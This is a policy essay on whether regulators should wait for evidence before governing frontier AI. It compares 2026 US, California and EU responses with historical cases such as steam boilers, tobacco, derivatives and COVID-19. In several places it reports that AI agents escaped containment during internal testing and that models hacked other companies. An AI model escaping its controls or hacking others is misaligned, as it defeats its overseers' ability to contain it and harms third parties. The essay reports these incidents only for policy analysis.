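The White House chose another voluntary measure. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". Basu reports that it provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Each company remains responsible for developing its own technology safely, though the accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

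Five days later, Trump announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It began work in mid-October with a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

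If the companies meet the first deadline, they will have auditors 93 days after signing, far sooner than a new statute could have required, but missing the deadline would not break any law.

### Bills without a law

Congress had several proposals by then. In June, two House members from different parties published a 269-page draft that would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents. On 23 July, a bipartisan group proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would impose similar duties that vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block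 unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

In September, senators twice blocked bills from passing by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if nobody objects. In mid-September, a senator blocked John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, as The Express Tribune reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 29 September, while the companies were at the White House, Ted Cruz objected to a bill from Mark Warner.

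Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz thought the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for independent judges and a solution to conflicting state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily.

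A single objection is weak evidence of what most senators wanted, and Warner's bill did not yet have a number. Better evidence of delay is that Cruz's own negotiations had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and his Democratic partner, Amy Klobuchar, both said there would be no committee action before the November election. The two senators disagreed about who should regulate and what should happen to state laws, but neither had refused to act on the evidence. More evidence of danger would not settle either disagreement.

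The proposals became stronger after the election. In November, Wheatley (2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*) reported that lawmakers had formed a cross-party group on AI safety. On 19 November, three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and one of them, Sara Jacobs, cited models that escape from tests and hack other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). By 4 December, Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer).

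| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER, as revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three, but see a serious problem with its timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Bills also expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January. If the new Congress passed SAFE AI on its first day, most of its rules would apply from about July 2028, about 27 months after the announcement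 of Mythos Preview. At the pace METR measured in November, the time horizon of the best models would double five times during those 18 months, growing 32-fold.

### California

California had a binding AI law in force before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, 15 months after the veto and 96 days before the announcement.

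SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they assess catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Warner's federal bill would have given developers more time to report in both cases.

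Waiting helped in one respect, because the year between the two bills produced a law that more people, including Ball, could accept. But the law is weaker, because it leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, California could learn more about a model like Mythos Preview but had no way to stop its release. In November 2026, more than two years after the veto, a report proposed emergency shutdown powers for the state.

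The law also took effect in time because legislators did not wait for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. If they had started on 7 April 2026 and taken the same 15 months, it would have taken effect in July 2027.

Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) describes Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models. About three months later, the signatories of the White House accord voluntarily promised to use outside auditors.

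### The European Union

Europe began much earlier. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the law entered into force in August 2024. The Commission's power to enforce the law's rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

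The agent incidents were therefore an early test of an existing law. Euronews reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Even without the need to draft a new law, about four months passed between the first reports of the incidents and the planned investigations, which may or may not lead to a restriction.

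Some lawyers argue that the law may not apply, because its research exemption covers tests inside a company, which is where the agents escaped from. If they are right, Europe's exemption is an example of what Ball feared from early rules. Legislators wrote it before anyone had seen this kind of accident, and it may now protect the activity that caused it. American legislators who have seen the incidents can at least write a definition that covers them.

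The EU's postponement of another part of the Act is evidence against Ball's fear of entrenchment. The Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to choose job applicants. The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It came into force on 27 July 2026. These rules mostly concern everyday uses of AI, so the postponement did little to weaken control of frontier models, but it shows that legislators can loosen an early AI law in about eight months when they want to.

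| Measure | Starting point | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on two models | Officials learn of a jailbreak, June 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | Within two weeks or so |
| US executive order | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | June 2026 | 8 weeks |
| EU postponement of high-risk duties | Proposal, November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| California's SB 53 | Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | January 2026 | 15 months |
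| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years and 3 months |

### Whether the response was proportionate

The American response looks reasonable judged by the harm that had occurred, since neither Mythos Preview nor the agents had caused a catastrophe. The government repaired its own computers faster, obtained early access to models and used force when it thought a company had made a mistake. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, by Holland & Knight lawyers Austin and Barsky (2026), calls the June order a notable shift from a nearly hands-off approach. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), suggests that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

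A supporter of waiting can add that a quick statute might have been a bad one. If Congress had written the June order into law that month, the law would have covered only models' hacking ability at the time of release. Two months later the public learned that agents had escaped during testing, which the law would not have covered. The bills of November and December were written with those incidents in mind and also cover the use of models inside companies.

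The opposing reading is that the warning produced a great deal of activity but little protection against a company that does not want to cooperate. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview voluntarily, and no federal rule helped limit the damage from the agents. After eight months, a new developer could still build a model as capable as Mythos Preview and release it without telling the federal government. Officials might then use export controls or another emergency power, but only if they heard about the model in time and nobody had published the weights.

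The second reading seems stronger, because a safety rule has to work on the least careful developer. The first is right that harm so far has been limited, but that is partly because of the warnings governments happened to get. A careful company announced the first danger, and the second danger did little damage. Ball's 2024 essay also combined two claims that should be judged separately. He was right that officials would not stay indifferent for 6 to 18 months, since they did something within four weeks. But eight months into that period, their concern had still not produced a general rule that developers must obey.

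How much this matters depends on the measure a danger calls for. If an emergency order against one American company is enough, Washington can act within weeks. If a new regulator with testers and enforceable standards is needed, setting it up would probably take more than two years, even if Congress moves quickly in January. Officials also may not use the legal powers they have. Lau and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had published no additions to its trade blacklist since October 2025, reportedly to avoid tension with China, although an interagency committee had approved adding more than 100 companies.

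### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, has argued that it may take a crisis to get agreement on AI. Much of the American record fits this view. Federal officials began to act after Mythos Preview, and the accord and the toughest bills came after the agent incidents. In September, Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election, but that otherwise the subject could wait for the post-election session.

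California and the European Union both passed binding laws without an AI disaster, which counts against the argument that such rules require one. Even in Washington, two warnings that caused little damage were enough to change what politicians were willing to propose. In June, the leading House draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, but none of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws. The argument is more convincing for agreements between rival countries, which have no common legislature to outvote those who object.

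A policy of waiting cannot rely on a crisis, though, because a warning is meant to prevent the first serious harm. A crisis helps only if it is small and a larger one would otherwise follow. Proposals that are ready when a crisis happens also have an advantage, so a government that expects to legislate in a panic has a reason to draft its bills beforehand. Congress now has several bills that it did not have in April.

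On 20 November Transformer argued that policy can still move fast. This is clearly true when one person has the authority to decide, as with the export controls, or when the measure is voluntary. Acting quickly is harder for Congress. On 12 June it let Section 702, a major foreign surveillance power, lapse after repeated deadlock, although the deadline was known in advance and many members considered the power vital to national security. The new AI bills appeared quickly by congressional standards, but legislators still have to agree on one. Of the measures in SAFE AI, the emergency halting orders would help soonest, because they would not have to wait 18 months for the rest of the system.

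## What happened when regulators waited on earlier technologies

Governments had to decide when to regulate new technologies long before AI, and the results of some of those decisions are now known. Waiting to regulate internet shopping did little harm, but waiting to regulate steam boilers, cigarettes and derivatives (a type of financial contract) did a great deal. Scientists working with recombinant DNA accepted limits before anything had gone wrong. In early 2020, governments decided late to take drastic measures against COVID-19, then took them very quickly.

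The dates in the table are partly a matter of judgement, because people disagree about when a warning became credible and when a rule began to work.

| Case | First credible warning | First effective rule | Harm in between | Could anyone undo it? | What prompted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US internet commerce | Fraud, known from the start | Existing consumer law | Mostly small losses | Usually, with a refund | Particular problems as they appeared |
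| US steam boilers | 1817 | 1852 | Over 3,000 deaths | No | A series of explosions |
| US cigarettes | 1950 | 1971 | Millions of deaths | Only partly, by quitting | Official health reports |
| US private derivatives | 1998 | 2010 | Part of the 2008 financial crisis | Partly, at public expense | The crisis |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | 1976 | None known | Perhaps not | A warning from the scientists |
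| COVID-19 in the US and Britain | 31 December 2019 | March 2020 | Fast-growing infections | No | Forecasts and filling hospitals |

### Internet commerce and social media

In July 1997, the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which called for private companies to lead and for government to provide a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple" legal environment. Congress took a similar approach. In 1996 it passed Section 230, which protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, and in 1998 it suspended new taxes on internet access.

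Online shopping grew quickly, American companies came to dominate much of it, and no disaster followed. It is hard to say how much the policy helped, since the United States also had a huge home market, plenty of venture capital and excellent computer science departments. Waiting did little harm because a dishonest online shop harmed customers one at a time, fraud was already illegal, and card companies could often refund the money. Congress could also address particular problems separately, as it did in 1998 with a law on collecting data from young children.

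The same light approach later covered social media companies that had not existed in 1997. Critics blame these companies for depression and anxiety among teenagers. In 2023 the US Surgeon General said he could not conclude that social media was safe enough for children, but many researchers find only small or inconsistent links with poor mental health. Australia stopped waiting and banned children under 16 from holding accounts, effective December 2025.

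More than a decade of mass use has not settled whether the critics are right, and waiting did lasting harm to many people who are now adults, or whether Australia has responded to a false alarm. This is partly because the companies hold much of the best data. Some of Facebook's internal research on teenagers became public in 2021 only because an employee, Frances Haugen, leaked it.

### Steam boilers

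In 1817, Philadelphia's city authorities asked a panel of experts about steamboat boiler explosions, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. They sent the panel's recommendations to the state legislature, which ignored them. Alabama became the first state to require inspections in 1826. By one calculation, 41 per cent of all the steamboats ever built had had serious accidents by then. Other states followed, but each law covered only journeys within that state.

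Congress acted on steamboat safety mostly after disasters. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) recounts that an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers, which historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. The institute's team spent five years on experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry, and disproved several popular theories about why boilers exploded. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that summer.

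The law was weak. It did not define a safe boiler, and judges appointed the inspectors, whose only income was the $5 that boat owners paid for each inspection. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. In 1852 Congress passed a much stricter law that required government inspectors to license engineers and pilots and to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It also required safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it.

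Langlois and colleagues estimated explosions and deaths per mile travelled on the western rivers. The totals below are their rates multiplied by their traffic figures.

| Year | Miles travelled by passengers and crew | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 million | 4 | 30 | 0.60 |
| 1838 | 594 million | 14 | 282 | 0.47 |
| 1852 | 2,036 million | 16 | 238 | 0.12 |
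| 1853 | 2,295 million | 5 | 10 | 0.004 |
| 1860 | 2,777 million | 6 | 111 | 0.04 |

Steamboats became much safer before any effective law regulated them, which supporters of waiting can cite. Deaths per mile fell by about 80 per cent between 1825 and 1852, as builders made better boilers and pumps and ownership became more concentrated. But traffic grew fortyfold, so the number of people killed each year rose about eightfold.

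Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect, but the 1852 law had a large one. From 1853 to 1860, the rate of explosions averaged about 63 per cent below what the earlier trend predicted. They could not rule out other causes, though the timing of the drop matched 1852 better than the other years they tried.

Their figures also imply that explosions killed about 1,560 people on the western rivers from 1839 to 1852, after the weak law and before the strong one. A strict law in 1838 might have saved several hundred of them. It could not have saved as many as the 1852 law did, because some of the best safety equipment came into use only around 1850.

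In *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), Langlois and colleagues attribute the delay in regulating steamboat boilers to opposition from owners, disagreement about why boilers exploded, and doubts about whether Congress had the power to interfere with private property. Better information could have settled only the disagreement about causes, and only if it reached the people involved. The Franklin Institute printed 500 separate copies of its findings, and few people working on the rivers knew of them. A government report summarised them for a much wider audience in 1849. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than the laws, which supports Casper and colleagues' view that governments should produce evidence and not just wait for it.

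Even the 1852 law depended on enforcement. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed well over a thousand people. In 1871 Congress put steamboat inspection under a central federal service.

### Tobacco

In 1950 large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. American cigarette companies responded in 1954 by promising in newspaper advertisements to pay for research into whether smoking was harmful. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. A year later, as Casper and colleagues recount, a cancer doctor urged Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence".

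By 1965 the evidence already met that standard. The tobacco industry gained from every further study as long as it could describe the question as open. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product."

Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. Whether the ban should count as the first effective rule is debatable, since taxes and smoke-free laws probably did more to reduce smoking in later decades. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration general authority over tobacco until 2009. The Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since the 1964 report.

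Some people who ask for more evidence do so in good faith. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to early action partly to companies protecting their short-term profits and partly to scientists who want very strong proof before they accept that one thing causes another. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, so strong proof that smoking causes it took a long time to gather.

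### Derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or whether a borrower repays a loan. Firms can trade derivatives on a public exchange or privately ("over the counter"). In 1993 the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, exempted many private derivatives from most of its rules, and several scandals and large losses followed.

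In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* asked whether the exemptions for these contracts still made sense. The face value of the main types had grown about two and a half times in two and a half years, to $28.7 trillion. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, since the contracts' market value was about 3 per cent of that figure. Government auditors had counted 360 substantial losses among users. The commission proposed no rules, said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and promised that any new restrictions would not apply retroactively.

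Even so, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission announced "grave concerns" about the document as soon as it came out. They feared it would cast doubt on whether existing contracts were legal. This was a real drawback of the inquiry, because banks need to know that courts will enforce their contracts. They could have removed the doubt by protecting existing contracts while the inquiry continued, but they asked Congress to stop the commission from regulating the market.

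Brooksley Born, who chaired the commission in 1998, describes in *Deregulation* (2011) how the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly defaulted that September on derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion. The fund had built up this position on less than $5 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue by 14 of the fund's trading partners. Within weeks, Congress passed a moratorium on new derivatives rules from the commission, and in December 2000 it removed all of the commission's authority over the market.

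The market then grew more than sevenfold, to a face value of $673 trillion in June 2008. The insurer AIG had sold protection on $79 billion of risky mortgage securities without setting aside money in case it had to pay. When AIG could not meet its obligations, the government committed more than $180 billion to its rescue. Congress brought the market under regulation in July 2010, twelve years after the commission had asked its questions.

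Congress received a serious warning and responded by removing the regulator's power to act, which is different from waiting for evidence. The case is also an example of Collingridge's dilemma, since the market became much larger and more profitable as evidence of its danger accumulated. Born notes that the financial sector spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis.

People disagree about how much of the crisis a rule in 1998 would have prevented. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated for Congress, called the 2000 law "a key turning point" on the way to the crisis. Born was a member and voted for its report, so its account is not independent of hers. Four of the ten members dissented. Wallison complained in *Dissenting Statement* that the majority had not shown how long-standing practices such as unregulated derivatives suddenly produced a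 worldwide crisis. The other three, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, listed ten essential causes in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, beginning with a credit bubble and a housing bubble.

The AIG rescue is strong evidence that unregulated derivatives made the crisis worse, but it doesn't show that Born's inquiry would have led to a rule good enough to prevent it. Her inquiry might have ended with no change, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that regulators often failed to use powers they already had.

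### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Nobody had fallen ill, but they worried that, for example, a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to put off the most dangerous experiments.

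The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Researchers had to use sealed laboratories for the riskier experiments and, in many cases, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. As researchers gained experience without any accident, officials began to relax the guidelines in 1978 and had removed most restrictions by the early 1980s. Human insulin from modified bacteria went on sale in 1982.

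The precautions did slow some research. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on human insulin to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, because work with human DNA required strict containment. But the harm to research was modest because officials could loosen the guidelines without a new law. This is close to the case in Pindyck's model where acting early is better because the policy is easy to repeal.

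AI developers would find such restraint harder. Recombinant DNA research in 1974 was a small field whose leaders knew one another, and most American researchers in it depended on federal grants that the government could withdraw. Few of them were competing for customers. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that early rules can be flexible and impose little burden, but weaker evidence that rival companies would agree to them.

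Early rules can also outlast their purpose. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person carrying a red flag to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and limited the vehicle's speed to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament had in mind steam engines weighing 12 tons or more, but the law later applied to light motor cars as well. Parliament did not raise the speed limit to 14 miles an hour until 1896. Some historians blame the law for Britain's late start in making cars. This may exaggerate the damage, because the first practical petrol cars appeared in about 1886. But the rule's long survival supports Ball's fear of locking in a poorly targeted law.

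### COVID-19

Ball cited the pandemic as evidence that the US government acts quickly once it feels threatened. It did act quickly in March 2020, when President Trump declared a national emergency on the 13th and Congress passed a relief package worth about $2 trillion two weeks later. In Britain, people had to stay at home from the evening of 23 March.

Yet the World Health Organization had learned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December and declared an international emergency on 30 January. The American declaration came more than ten weeks after the first report, and the British order nearly 12 weeks after it. Some of the delay came from poor measurement. The first American test kits were faulty, so officials could not tell how far the virus had spread.

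A delay of a few weeks matters a great deal when cases multiply. If cases double every *T* days, a delay of *D* days multiplies them by 2 to the power of *D*/*T*. The table shows how many cases there would be when a measure took effect, starting from 1,000 on the first day it could have been in place.

| Delay | Cases double every 3 days | Cases double every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
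| 1 week | 5,000 | 2,200 |
| 2 weeks | 25,400 | 5,000 |
| 3 weeks | 128,000 | 11,300 |

The formula applies only while nothing slows the spread, and many people had begun to stay at home before governments told them to. A delay therefore changes the final number of deaths by much less than it changes the number of cases at the start. Britain's official inquiry estimated in November 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half the total. The estimate comes from a model and excludes the harm that lockdown did to schooling and livelihoods.

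Some AI harms could multiply in a similar way while regulators wait. A program that copies itself from computer to computer would spread, and more people might use a published model for fraud. But waiting does not by itself create more copies of a dangerous model that stays inside one company.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency has published two large collections of cases in which governments ignored early warnings. The first, in 2001, covered hazards such as asbestos and drew 12 lessons for policymakers. All of its cases were ignored warnings, although the editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, acting on a warning that proved false. They received none they considered suitable. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added new cases, including lead in petrol.

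In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples by searching the writings of people who accuse governments of overreacting and by interviewing experts. They found 88 alleged false alarms about health or the environment. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 per cent or more, that the risk was not real. They relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national reviews, and then on individual studies.

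Only four of the 88 met this definition. Their full list breaks down as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Government took no action | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy had risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
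| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

In 1977 the United States required a health warning on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism that causes the cancer in rats does not appear to operate in people. In 1971 American officials had farmers plant extra maize in case Southern corn leaf blight ruined the harvest again, which it did not. After safety worries arose in the late 1960s, American regulators approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food for many years.

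The remaining case, the 1976 swine flu vaccination program, is the most useful for thinking about triggers. In January of that year, a new strain infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the program, and no pandemic occurred. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The program's direct costs exceeded $100 million, and lawsuits probably cost a similar amount.

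A member of the expert committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this, reportedly because its leaders thought distributing the vaccine would take too long. They had reason to worry, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before a large outbreak. A stockpile would have avoided the false alarm, but it would have protected people in a real pandemic only if health workers could deliver the vaccine fast enough. Similarly, a law that a government drafts in advance and holds until a trigger can avoid a false alarm, but it will protect people only if the government can put it into effect fast enough.

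Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid justified precautions. They add that unnecessary rules can lead to useful research, and that governments can catch an unnecessary rule quickly. The last point doesn't fit their own saccharin case, in which the warning lasted until 2000.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review. He praised the idea of checking how often precaution goes wrong, but objected that the reviewers called many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. In his view, they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, or statistical links as proof of cause. He argued that such criteria could hide false alarms even if there were many. Some of the verdicts support his criticism. For example, the list includes monosodium glutamate as a real risk,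 though food regulators generally consider it safe.

Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could check it. The 32 unsettled cases matter most, because if all of them were false alarms that had led to regulation, the number of such cases would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of the list. Nuclear power is also open to argument, as critics say that excessive fear stopped the United States from building reactors and left it burning more coal. Hansen and Tickner answer that there was no formal ban, and that power companies had begun to delay and cancel orders for financial reasons years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

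Hansen and Tickner started with 88 accusations of overreaction and upheld 4 of them. That share doesn't measure how often early rules are unnecessary, which would require starting with a list of precautionary rules. The 88 cases also leave out recombinant DNA research, perhaps the best-known case of scientists taking early precautions against a danger that never appeared.

### What the cases can prove

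Any collection of famous cases makes waiting look worse than it is, because an explosion or a financial crisis leaves behind inquiries, lawsuits and books, while a harmless delay leaves little record. Later accounts can also inflate death tolls. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, reports more than 700 deaths from boiler explosions in the eight months before that law, but the figures from Langlois and colleagues imply 238 deaths on the western rivers in the whole of 1852.

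Waiting did no harm in some of the 11 cases where governments took no action on an alarm. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, and much larger studies found no link. Withdrawing it as a precaution could have led to outbreaks of measles. But inaction was wrong in at least one of the 11 cases, that of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that seriously injured many women before its maker stopped selling it in 1974.

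Most of the harms in these cases also built up slowly and in public. Steamboat boilers usually exploded at or near a dock, often in front of a crowd. The worst explosions killed more than a hundred people, but the rest of the country could learn from each one, and a law that came decades late still saved many lives. Criminal hacking with AI may follow this pattern, with many small attacks before a very large one. The history of boilers is a poor guide to a danger that might first appear as a single catastrophe, or that develops inside a company where no outsider can see it.

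AI can also spread much faster than these technologies did. Traffic on the western rivers took 27 years to grow fortyfold, while ChatGPT gained about 100 million users within two months. Pick-upau's *The Cost of Ignoring the Warning Signs*, a repost of a statement by the environment agency, warns that risks from new technologies may now spread faster than society can understand them and respond.

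But a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it much more easily than anyone could withdraw a boiler. Inspectors had to visit each steamboat, whereas Anthropic cut off every customer's access to two models within days in June 2026. This helps a government that waits, provided the company still controls the only copies. Models with published weights are harder to remove than boilers were, because downloaded copies do not wear out. The average steamboat on the western rivers was little more than three years old, so a dangerous design soon went out of service.
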